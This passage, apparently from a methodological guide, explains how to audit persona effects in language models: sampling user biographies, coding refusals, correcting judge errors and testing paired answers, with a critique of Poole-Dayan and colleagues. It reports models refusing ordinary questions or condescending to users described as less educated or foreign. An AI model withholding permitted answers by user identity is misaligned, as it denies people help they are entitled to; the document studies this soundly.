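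Matched biographies avoid most of these problems, because whatever the two texts share affects both scores. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a trait as the change in the log odds of one answer over another between two prompts that ask the same question and differ in exactly one attribute. The study's prompts assigned the persona to the model, not to the user, but the definition suits both cases. In all six pairs of models tested, patterns of effects learned from the original wording predicted answers to reworded prompts less well than patterns fitted to the new wording. A matched pair can isolate a trait's effect for its own wording, but an audit needs several pairs before it can generalize.

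The groups must also receive the same set of base texts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, attached 40 pairs of names to each of 12 fictitious profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage, so every group had identical applications. In a side experiment on wording, they used a subset that gave the two groups different applications, and applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When they compared the groups on shared applications, the difference was 0.01.

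### Two biographies with the same label

In the appendices of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, several labels, such as "US, high education", occur in both the country and education experiments. Comparing the results for the same label is a useful check on how much the particular text matters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SciQ. Without a biography, Llama 3 scored 88.7% and Claude 3 Opus 95.6%.

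| Model and label | Country experiment, male name | Country experiment, female name | Education experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, US, high education | 89.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3, Iran, high education | 89.7 | 89.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3, US, low education | 75.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3, Iran, low education | 74.8 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, US, high education | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.1 |
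| Claude 3 Opus, Iran, high education | 92.9 | 91.3 | 94.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, US, low education | 92.3 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Iran, low education | 79.8 | 80.1 | 69.3 |

Llama 3 scored slightly higher than in the control condition with two highly educated Americans and 21 points lower with a third. Chance cannot explain this difference, because with 1,000 questions the standard error of the difference between two such scores is below 2 points, even if the repeated runs add no information. The biographies in the country experiment did not lower Llama's score for any highly educated user, so the drop came from something in the particular texts, not from the mere presence of a biography.

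The country experiment used biographies of real doctoral students, and the printed examples are a few short sentences about degrees and an interest in computational linguistics. The education experiment used model-written biographies that include hobbies and other personal details. For less educated users, both experiments used generated text, but in the country experiment the researchers edited it to resemble the real biographies. Readers cannot tell from the scores which of these differences matters.

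The choice of text even reverses one conclusion. In the country experiment, Llama 3 scores about 14 points lower with the less educated American than with the highly educated one. In the education experiment, which uses matched texts, it scores 7 points higher with the less educated American, but 11 points lower with the less educated Iranian. Claude's result is more robust. Its accuracy drops for the less educated Iranian in both experiments, by 11 to 13 points in one and about 25 in the other, though the size of the drop remains uncertain.

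The male and female versions of a biography differ in little more than the name, and they are never more than 2 points apart in the table. They are nearly copies of one text, so they should not count as two independent biographies.

### Why more questions do not solve the problem

The uncertainty in a group's average score has several sources. Suppose that a group has B biographies, that the model answers Q questions after each one, and that the auditor repeats everything in R runs. Each score then contains three kinds of variation:

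- s_B is the standard deviation between biographies in their overall effect on accuracy. One text about a less educated user lowers every score a little, and another does not.
- s_BQ is the variation specific to a combination of biography and question, as when a mention of fishing affects only the questions about animals.
- s_e is the variation between runs of the same prompt.

Averaging reduces each kind according to how many independent draws of it the audit contains. There are B biographies, BQ combinations of biography and question, and BQR responses. The variance of the group mean is therefore approximately

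s_B²/B + s_BQ²/(BQ) + s_e²/(BQR).

Differences in difficulty between questions do not appear because they cancel when both groups receive the same questions. Q and R are absent from the first term, so asking even a million questions would not reduce the uncertainty from having only one biography.

Suppose the scores of biographies within a group have a standard deviation of 5 points. The variances of two groups add when we compare them, so with one biography per group, the difference has a standard error of at least 5 × √2, or 7.1 points. That minimum falls to 3.2 points with five biographies per group and 1.6 with twenty. Even with twenty, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points in each direction.

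The same number of responses can therefore give very different precision. Suppose s_BQ and s_e are both 20 points and the auditor collects 4,000 responses for each group. One biography with 1,000 questions and four runs of each gives a standard error of 7.1 points, while twenty biographies with 200 questions each and a single run give 1.7 points. With only one biography, asking ten times as many questions barely reduces the standard error.

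A significance test that treats the responses as independent does not reveal the problem. With accuracy near 90% and 4,000 responses per group, it assumes a standard error of about 0.7 points, so any difference above 1.3 points counts as significant. If the two groups do not differ on average but individual biographies vary by 5 points, about 85% of such audits will report a significant difference. The two texts do have different effects, but attributing the difference to the groups is a mistake.

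The repeated labels give only a crude check on the 5-point figure, because each has just two distinct texts. They imply a standard deviation of about 16 points for Llama 3 with highly educated Americans, 7 or 8 for Claude with less educated Iranians, and less than 1 for both models with less educated Americans. An auditor should estimate the standard deviation for each model and group, which requires at least two biographies per group and preferably many more.

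Matching reduces the number of texts that an audit needs. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that when every stimulus appears in both conditions, differences in the stimuli's overall levels no longer add to the error, and only differences in the size of the effect do. If the effect of low education varies by 2 points from one base text to another, ten matched pairs give a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for ten unrelated biographies per group. Matching helps less when the effect varies widely, as it did between Llama's two matched pairs.

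### Treating a few texts as a category

Psychologists and linguists have known this mistake for decades as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a term from a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his example, in which an experimenter tests whether people perform a task better with nouns than with verbs. The experimenter picks some of each, finds a significant difference and generalizes to all nouns and verbs. A second experimenter who picks other words may get a different result. The first analysis treated the words as fixed, meaning the only ones of interest, but the conclusion required treating them as random, meaning a sample from a larger set. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases false positives could be at least ten times as frequent as intended.

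The same problem arises when people serve as the stimuli. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny argued that researchers seldom account for the sampling of stimuli, despite many warnings. In a later review, they noted that a small set of stimuli also limits an experiment's power, its probability of detecting a real effect. With eight stimuli, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling that can be well below 100%. In a persona audit, questions and runs take the place of participants, so adding more of them runs into the same ceiling.

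*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes a case that closely resembles the conflicting biographies. Studies of child witnesses disagreed on whether jurors find children less credible than adults, and most had used one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues showed jurors testimony from 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. When a study uses one person per category, Wells and Windschitl suggest describing the results by the individual's name instead of the category. An audit would then report that "Claude answered Alexei less accurately than Sharon" instead of "Claude answered less educated users less accurately", which hides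 the limits of the evidence.

Repeating an audit with the same texts does not correct the mistake, because any peculiarity of Alexei's paragraph will affect the second audit too. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use a new and often larger sample of stimuli.

The variance formula assumes that the biographies are random draws from a population, which in practice is whatever the author or the generating model tends to write. Jimmy from Texas and Alexei from Russia both go fishing and repair old cars, while the two highly educated users read books and volunteer. Twenty more biographies from the same prompt might well repeat these hobbies. The average would look precise, but education and hobbies would still vary together.

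Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, goes further and argues that psychologists should choose stimuli to rule out rival explanations within the experiment, whereas they have been choosing them to resemble the stimuli left out. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, which he wrote with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, proposes a procedure for drawing stimuli from defined strata and a plot that shows the result for each stimulus. For biographies, an auditor could list occupations, hobbies and family details in advance and assign them equally to both education levels. This assignment deals with shared confounds, which a larger sample leaves in place, but the auditor still needs a large sample. The plot would show whether a group average depends on one or two texts.

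### When one biography is enough

Variation between biographies doesn't matter when a claim concerns a single text. If a company inserts the same default profile into every conversation, an audit of that profile needs to test only that text. One biography can also refute a general statement, such as a developer's assurance that a model's accuracy never depends on the user's background. One is also enough to check whether an update has fixed a known failure, such as withholding the answer about ovulation from Alexei. In these cases the first term of the formula drops out, and more questions and runs do increase the precision.

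A fixed biography is also acceptable when the experiment varies something else. Someone comparing two system prompts could put Alexei's biography before every question in both conditions. The comparison would then be valid for Alexei, but the result might not hold for other users.

### Measuring background variation with control personas

Even persona descriptions that should be interchangeable produce somewhat different scores, and control personas measure this variation. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 roles, such as a profession, a religion or a nationality, along with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant". Since the paraphrases mean the same thing, any spread in their scores reflects sensitivity to wording. The roles produced a wider spread than the paraphrases on every task. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's best and worst roles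 were 38.56 points apart.

The comparison was most informative for refusals. The researchers called a category of roles disparate if its refusal rates varied more than those of the control personas. Mistral-7B met this criterion in all twelve categories and GPT-4 in only four, so in the other eight, GPT-4's refusal rates varied no more than rewording alone could produce. Refusal rates also differed between near-synonyms. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person", so an audit that used only one of these labels would have reached a very different result from one that used the other.

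These roles belonged to the model, and rewording a two-word phrase changes much less than rewriting a biography. The control personas for a biography audit should therefore be whole biographies that vary in details irrelevant to the question. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) used unrelated traits as controls. When a model simulated a risk-seeking person, its answers left the middle of the scale 99% of the time. When "punctual" or "detail-oriented" replaced "risk-seeking", they did so 12% of the time. The 12% is a baseline for the effect of naming any trait.

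The number of control personas affects the comparison. The gap between the best and worst scores will be roughly 30% wider among 162 personas than among 30, even if both sets of scores come from the same normal distribution. *Principled Personas* (2025) measures robustness by the worst result among irrelevant personas, which also tends to get worse as the list grows. Standard deviations, which Luz de Araujo and Roth used for refusals, do not have this problem.

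Vohra and Ravikiran built a similar check into their rankings of job applicants. Besides comparing races, they formed placebo groups from names of the same race and gender and analyzed them in the same way. Any difference between placebo groups must come from chance or from the design. An auditor with twenty biographies of less educated users can do the same without collecting more data, by repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups of ten and recording the difference between the groups' averages.

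## Deciding what counts as a refusal

How an audit defines a refusal can change its result. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Gemma 3 12B had to complete fragments of encyclopedia text, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". It failed in 1,743 of 13,206 cases. It openly declined in 38 of these, and in the other 1,705 it asked for the full prompt or more context, or evaded the task in some other way. Out of 2,201 prompts for each group, users who stated that they were White received 15 open refusals and users who stated that they were Black received 7. With evasions included, the totals were 455 and 637. Black users therefore fare much worse under the broad definition but slightly better under the narrow one, though counts of 15 and 7 could easily differ by chance.

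### Labels for a codebook

A codebook is a written set of rules for labeling replies. A persona audit needs at least five labels.

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | The reply contains none of the requested answer | The model offers to talk about fishing instead |
| Partial refusal | The reply answers part of the question and withholds the rest | The model names a drug but will not give the dose |
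| Hedged answer | The reply answers in full and adds a warning or expresses doubt | The model picks an option and suggests seeing a doctor |
| Invalid format | The reply engages with the question, but nobody can score it | The model discusses all the options and chooses none |
| Answer in character | The model writes as if it were the user | The model mentions "my village" |

Coders should record the last label alongside the others, because an answer in character can also be correct, wrong or a refusal.

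Published codebooks differ on where these boundaries fall. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) studied requests for hateful text about various groups. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if it complied but added a disclaimer, which is a hedged answer under the table above. The difference matters in a persona audit because the user still receives a full answer despite the disclaimer.

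Requests for clarification are harder to classify. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels them ambiguous when the prompt is harmless but incomplete, and counts vague deflections with no content as refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* counts both as refusals, arguing that either reply makes the user do extra work and that a real need for context would arise equally often for every identity. This justifies comparing the rates between users, since the fragments were the same for all of them, but it does not show that the model was withholding anything, because the fragments really are incomplete. A separate label for clarification requests would let readers see the result with and without them.

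*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies replies in layers instead of using a single list of categories. Coders first decide whether the model complied fully, partially or not at all. For non-compliant replies, they then record the reason given and features of the wording, such as an apology or a hedge. This suits persona audits because the first layer gives the refusal rate and the later ones show whether the model refuses some users more politely than others.

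### Keywords, model judges and human coders

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for typical phrases. *Dialect vs Demographics* used a list of thirteen, including "I cannot", "As an AI" and "please provide". A keyword search gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals with unusual wording and can flag answers that contain a listed phrase but aren't refusals. Auditors can also use a language model to classify each whole reply by written criteria. Human coders are slow, and auditors mostly use them to check the other two methods.

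*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) checked a keyword search and WildGuard, a model trained to classify refusals, against labels from three of its authors. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested a majority vote of three model judges on 50 replies that three people had also labeled. The table shows these results and the agreement between human coders in other studies.

| Study | Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
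|---|---|---|---|
| *There Is More to Refusal* | Keyword search and human consensus | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| *There Is More to Refusal* | WildGuard and human consensus | 96.3% | 0.93 |
| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | Panel of three models and human majority | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Two human coders | – | 0.84 |
| *Dialect vs Demographics* | Two human coders | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | Two human coders, first layer | 100% | 1.00 |

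These figures are probably higher than a persona audit would achieve. *There Is More to Refusal* measured agreement only on replies that the annotators had labeled unanimously, which leaves out the difficult ones. In the disputed replies, the model asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then helped a little. Khorramrouz and Levy found a similar pattern when they filtered out obvious refusals by keyword and had each model classify the rest of its own replies. This procedure scored 98.4 for full refusals but only 55.9 for partial refusals and 53.5 for compliance on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100.

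An overall percentage also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. The panel in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* recognized all 20 refusals but mislabeled 5 of the 30 other replies as refusals. Its **sensitivity**, the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, was 100%, and its **specificity**, the share of other replies that it labels correctly, was 83%. All five errors were borderline cases on which the human annotators had split two to one, and 30 replies are too few to estimate specificity precisely. But if only 4% of replies were refusals, about four in five of the replies flagged by a judge with this specificity would not be refusals.

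### Why kappa misleads when refusals are rare

Two coders who label almost everything "not a refusal" will usually agree, even if they assign the labels at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the coders agree. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

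A second coding task by Khorramrouz and Levy shows how the correction works. Two annotators judged whether a model had successfully rewritten hateful text to target a different group. One judged 94.09% of the 500 cases successful, and the other 84.93%. By chance they would have agreed on 0.9409 × 0.8493 + 0.0591 × 0.1507, or 80.8%, of cases. They actually agreed on 86.76%, so kappa is (0.868 − 0.808) / (1 − 0.808), or 0.31. If each annotator had reported success in half the cases, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.74.

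Kappa depends on how common refusals are as well as on how good the coding is. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94% has a kappa of 0.84 against the true labels when half the replies in the test set are refusals. When only 4% are refusals, the same judge has a kappa of 0.51. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the coding was careless if refusals are rare, and a high kappa from a balanced test set does not carry over to the audit itself. Kappa is undefined when both coders give the same single label to every reply, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This is probably why *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports 100% agreement but no kappa for one feature of the wording.

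The kappa of 0.996 in *Dialect vs Demographics* comes from a sample of 504 replies. The keyword search had flagged a third of them, compared with 13% of all Gemma's replies. This sampling also inflates the search's estimated sensitivity. The reviewers read 336 unflagged replies, half of them from Gemma, found two or three missed refusals, and calculated a sensitivity of 98.5%. In the full experiment, Gemma produced 11,463 unflagged replies. If the missed refusals in the sample were all Gemma's, the search missed about 170 in the full data, and its sensitivity was closer to 91%. That is still good, but the difference shows why an auditor should publish the counts behind a kappa and recalculate sensitivity for the real mix of replies.

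### How Poole-Dayan and colleagues coded the replies

Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted any reply that chose no option as a refusal. This rule is simple to apply, but it groups full refusals with replies in an invalid format and some answers given in character.

Their appendix prints seven randomly selected examples of condescending replies, and in several of them Claude speaks as the user. Asked about beating inflation, it began with a stage direction about speaking broken English and wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Asked a biology question, it explained that its own schooling had been practical and that it knew more about car repair and whittling, details from the biography of Jimmy, the Texan. This mistake was easy to make because nothing in the prompt identified the first-person biography as a description of the user.

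A model may fail to answer because it is withholding the answer or because it is playing a character who does not know it. Both leave the user without an answer, so both belong in a measure of service, but they may have different causes and remedies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may discourage a model from answering people it might misinform. Role-playing can occur without that effect, and a line stating that the biography describes the user might be enough to stop it. Role-playing could also lower accuracy, if the model chooses the option its character would believe.

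Role-playing also complicates the label for condescension. If the model imitates the broken English of the person it is addressing, that is mockery. If it has mistaken the biography for a role to play, the same words are a crude caricature but don't talk down to the user. Coders cannot always tell which case they are reading. In one reply, Claude addressed Alexei by name, imitated his English and gave him the correct answer, a bar graph.

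Role-playing does not explain all the refusals. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", and it refused to tell another which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs. These replies clearly address a user and withhold information that Claude gave in the control condition. The paper does not count the two kinds of refusal separately, so the share due to role-playing is unknown.

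The 43.74% figure for condescension has further problems. The paper describes the hand coding as covering refusals, but five of the seven printed examples contain an answer. Either some replies counted as refusals even though they answered the question, or the percentage also includes non-refusals. Two examples also do not match their captions. A reply listed under Iranian users mentions "your Russian village", and the reply in Jimmy's voice appears under foreign users.

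The researchers coded condescension themselves and report neither blinding nor agreement between coders. Complete blinding was impossible because many replies mention the user's village or hobbies. But the researchers could have replaced names, places and hobbies with neutral placeholders, mixed in replies from the control condition, and given everything to two outside coders. Asking the coders to guess the biography behind each reply would have shown how well the masking worked. *Framing the Narrative*, which scored short political texts, hid the experimental condition and the model's name from its judges. Coders' expectations are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 43.74% and under 1%, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

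### How coding errors create a false gap

Random errors in coding might seem harmless in a comparison, because they affect both groups. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for their effect:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The observed refusal rate includes both the refusals that the judge correctly labels and the answers that it mislabels as refusals. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If the judge is also better than chance, these errors shrink a real gap but do not create one.

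Judge errors that differ between groups can create a false difference in refusal rates. Suppose the true refusal rate is 4% for both highly educated and less educated users, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 99% for replies to highly educated users but 94% for replies to less educated users, perhaps because replies to less educated users contain more hedges or phrases such as "I do not know much".

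- For the highly educated users, the observed rate is 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.96, or 4.56%.
- For the less educated users, it is 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.06 × 0.96, or 9.36%.

The audit would report a gap of 4.8 points and twice the refusal rate for less educated users, although the model treated both groups alike. Collecting more replies would only narrow the confidence interval around the false gap. Specificity matters most when refusals are rare, because almost every reply is then a non-refusal that could be miscounted as a refusal.

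*The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of 26 models, used a refusal detector that made more errors on some models than on others. The detector combined a keyword search with a small model judge. After a check by human annotators, the researchers screened all 218,901 replies that the judge had labeled as refusals and concluded that 36.5% were probably not genuine. The false alarms were concentrated in FANAR-1.9B, which tends to write long, hedged and off-topic replies. After this screening, the study's main measure, a "tax" that it attributes to safety training, fell from 20.5% to 1.9% for that model. It fell from 27.3% to 11.6% for a second model and stayed about the same or rose slightly for the other 24. The study compared models rather than users, but a persona that makes replies longer and more hedged could have the same effect.

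### Correcting the rates

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0456 − 0.01) / 0.89 for the highly educated users and (0.0936 − 0.06) / 0.84 for the less educated users. Both equal 4%, and the false gap disappears.

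In practice, sensitivity and specificity are unknown. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have labeled. An auditor must do this separately for each group. With a pooled specificity of 96.5%, the corrected rates in the example would be 1.2% and 6.8%, so the correction would widen the false gap from 4.8 points to 5.5.

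Studies often assume equal error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the estimator to correct a model's judgments of whether two review comments made the same point. The calibration set gave a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The set contained no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, but the researchers applied the same error rates to such pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested. They accounted for the correction's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the error rates. A persona audit should do the same, because this uncertainty can be large. If the 94% specificity in the example came from 100 hand-labeled answers, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected rate of 4% would extend about 5 points in each direction. With 1,000 answers, it would still extend 1.7 points.

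*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the estimator also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator approaches zero. The estimator doesn't help when the judge finds no refusals. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% can't be used to infer the true rate. This applies to *Dialect vs Demographics*, where the keyword search found no refusals by Qwen, and nearly applies to GPT-4's rates in the Poole-Dayan study. Researchers can address this by reading a random sample of the unflagged replies. If none of 300 is a refusal, the true share of refusals among the unflagged replies is probably below 1%.

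A second method, which *Bias and Uncertainty* compares with Rogan-Gladen, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random subsample of the replies in each group, and the auditor calculates

corrected rate = human rate in the subsample + λ × (judge's rate in all other replies − judge's rate in the subsample)

Suppose people find 4.2% refusals among 1,000 replies to less educated users, while the judge flags 9.9% of the same replies and 9.4% of the rest. The subsample seems to contain slightly more refusal-like replies than the rest. With the weight λ equal to 1, the corrected rate is 4.2 + (9.4 − 9.9), or 3.7%. The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero and the human rate barely changes. This method is usually safer for a persona audit, because each group's subsample reflects the judge's errors for that group.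 However, it requires new human labels for every new model, whereas a Rogan-Gladen calibration can be reused across models if the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

### What happens when the judge changes

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the bias it introduces. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated drug trial in which annotators read patients' records for side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. The least accurate of three annotators, which mislabeled 15% of records at random, produced the closest estimate, 0.62. A second annotator was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of side effects in the treated group and 1% in the untreated group, and its estimate was 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate, with most of its errors in the untreated group, and its estimate was 1.43.

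Yang and Wang then had eight models relabel the data of two published studies. In a trial of a literacy program for schoolchildren, human graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44 on essay quality. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma 3 27B produced the largest of these, although its scores correlated less closely with the human scores (0.65) than those of the best-correlated model (0.73). In a study of Russian state television, the original coders had found that the news credited officials with good economic news more often than it blamed them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result.

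*Framing the Narrative* used three judges to score political replies on a five-point scale. The average effects barely depended on the choice of judge, but the share of cases in which loaded wording flipped the side that an open-weight model supported was 7.8% with one judge and 20.5% with another. A refusal rate resembles the flip rate because both depend on which side of a line each reply falls. The judges also agreed less about replies from closed models than about those from open-weight models, and the human validation covered only the open-weight models. An auditor should therefore repeat the main comparison with at least one other judge and validate the judges on every model tested.

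### Refused questions as missing data

After labeling the refusals, an auditor has to decide how to count them when comparing accuracy or advice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues divided the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, so a refusal counted the same as a wrong answer. This measures how often a user gets the right answer, but it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals.

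Excluding refusals from accuracy scores can reverse a comparison between users. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of each. If the model answers every question for one user, its accuracy is 77.5%. If it refuses a random half of the hard questions for a second user, its accuracy on the questions it answers is 83.3%, even though the second user receives fewer correct answers.

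Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this kind of bias in real data by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Of the 17,998 voters who reported a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian identity, the model labeled only about half, and it labeled 89.3% of those correctly. Claude appeared more accurate than pyethnicity, a traditional classifier, because it skipped difficult names. Pyethnicity correctly labeled 90.0% of the voters that both tools labeled, and 94.1% when it too could label only the half it was most confident about.

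The skipped names also distorted a comparison between groups. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Claude's labels overstated the difference by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues split this bias into two parts:

total bias = (estimate from the model's labels − estimate from true labels for the same people) + (estimate from true labels for those people − true value for everyone)

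The first part is misclassification, and the second is selection, the effect of who is missing. Selection accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years. The Black voters for whom Claude answered "Unknown" were older than average, while those it explicitly refused to classify were younger. A codebook that merged the two kinds of non-answer would have hidden these opposite patterns. Correcting the error rates could not remove the selection effect, because it occurred within each racial group. Filling the gaps with pyethnicity's labels reduced the total bias in the age difference to 0.1 years. Auditors using persona prompts have no second source for the missing answers, though they can rerun the prompt.

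*Framing the Narrative* resubmitted refused or unreadable biography prompts up to five times but kept the first-pass refusal rates separate. This is essential because reruns conceal refusals. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, six independent attempts will all fail only 1.6% of the time, but an ordinary user may not try six times.

| Model | Refused on first pass | Usable rating after reruns |
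|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | 100% |

Gemini's replies show why invalid formats need their own label. Gemini seldom refused, but it often wrote an overview of the issue without giving the requested rating, and raising the limit on reply length did not help. Usable ratings were also missing more often for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%), so the researchers excluded Gemini from the biography analysis.

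For the remaining models, the researchers checked how much the missing answers could matter. Claude Haiku's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.615 points on the five-point scale. The difference was 0.579 when they kept only the question-profile combinations it had answered for both kinds of user. They then filled in the missing answers to make the difference as low and as high as possible, which gave a range from −0.045 to 1.146. Such extreme patterns are unlikely, but because the range includes zero, the data alone do not establish the direction of the effect. For GPT-6 Luna, which answered almost everything, the range was only 0.676 to 0.682.

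*Dialect vs Demographics* analyzed the 706 prompts that Gemma completed for some users and refused for others. This holds prompt content constant, and the differences between identities remained highly significant. The researchers also treat the existence of these prompts as evidence that identity triggers refusals, but chance alone could produce them. The model responded to each prompt once under each of six conditions, so if it refused a prompt half the time regardless of the user, the outcomes would be mixed in 97% of cases. The evidence for an identity effect is how unevenly the refusals are distributed across identities.

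Restricting the analysis to mixed prompts also makes the gap look larger. The difference between Black and White users is 182 refusals either way, because prompts with the same outcome in all six conditions add nothing to it. Dividing by all 2,201 prompts gives a gap of 8.3 percentage points, while dividing by only the mixed prompts gives about 26 points.

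## Testing a difference when questions and runs repeat

Once every reply has a label, the auditor has to decide whether the difference between two conditions is larger than chance would produce. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a chi-square test, which assumes that all answers are independent. Persona data break this assumption because the model answers the same questions in every condition, and auditors often ask each question several times. Ignoring the shared questions usually makes the test more likely to miss a real difference, while counting repeated runs as independent answers makes false positives more likely.

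### Pairing answers by question

Rounded to the nearest question, Claude 3 Opus answers 639 of 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly in the control condition, which has no biography, and 619 with the biography of the highly educated Iranian man. If these scores came from one run of each, a chi-square test would give a p-value of about 0.24.

McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores every question on which the two conditions agree and looks only at those where the result changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the test statistic is

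χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

The net loss is 20 questions in any case, but the evidence depends on how many answers changed to produce it.

| Answers that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.6 to 4.3 |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 0.16 | −0.9 to 5.8 |
| 290 | 155 | 135 | 0.24 | −1.6 to 6.5 |

The last row shows the case the chi-square test assumes, where success on a question in one condition is independent of success on it in the other. About 290 answers would then change. With real models, the same questions are hard in both conditions, so the true number is normally lower. Here the drop is significant at the 0.05 level if at most 104 answers changed. Readers can't determine this from published percentages, so an audit should report b and c or release its results by question.

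Some answers change even between two runs of the control, and this noise limits how much pairing alone can reduce the standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for comparing two models on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points without pairing, 4 points with pairing, and 1 to 2 points when the analyst also averages many answers to each problem. A persona audit compares a model with itself, so pairing should help at least as much.

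### Repeated runs of the same question

Repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's answers to the chosen questions but add no new questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the corresponding mistake in psychology, which is to analyze 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and scores 659 out of 817 with a biography and 639 without. A chi-square test on one run of each gives a p-value of 0.22. If the auditor runs everything four times and enters all the answers into the test, the p-value falls to about 0.01, and with ten runs it falls to 0.0001, even though the extra runs are exact copies and add no information.

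Those scores are also close to those published by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who report that Claude scored 80.66% on TruthfulQA for the highly educated American man and 78.17% in the control, and mark the difference as significant at the 0.1 level. With one run per condition, a chi-square test would not reach that level. Treating two runs per condition as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is consistent with the reported level. Treating four as independent gives about 0.01, which would have been marked as significant at a stricter level. The control score also suggests that runs were pooled, since no whole number of correct answers out of 817 gives 78.17%.

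The 2024 version does not explain how the repeated runs entered the tests. The printed numbers suggest that the researchers counted them as independent, but they may instead have treated the control score as exact, which gives 0.085 with a single run of the biography. That would also be a mistake, because the control score has its own sampling error.

The study's largest effects do not depend on this question. Claude's 26-point fall on SciQ for the less educated Iranian persona is about 15 standard errors, even when calculated from one run of 1,000 questions per condition. The weaker significance marks are more doubtful. GPT-4's TruthfulQA score of 78.21% for the less educated American man is marked as p < 0.1, but the p-value is 0.16 when calculated from one run per condition.

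One reported p-value is hard to reproduce under any of these counts. Among less educated users, Claude reportedly does worse for women than for men on both datasets, with p below 0.005. On SciQ, the averages are 84.8% for women and 85.6% for men. Even if all four runs of the three biographies per gender are treated as independent, a chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers may have used a different test for this comparison.

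### How the two errors combine

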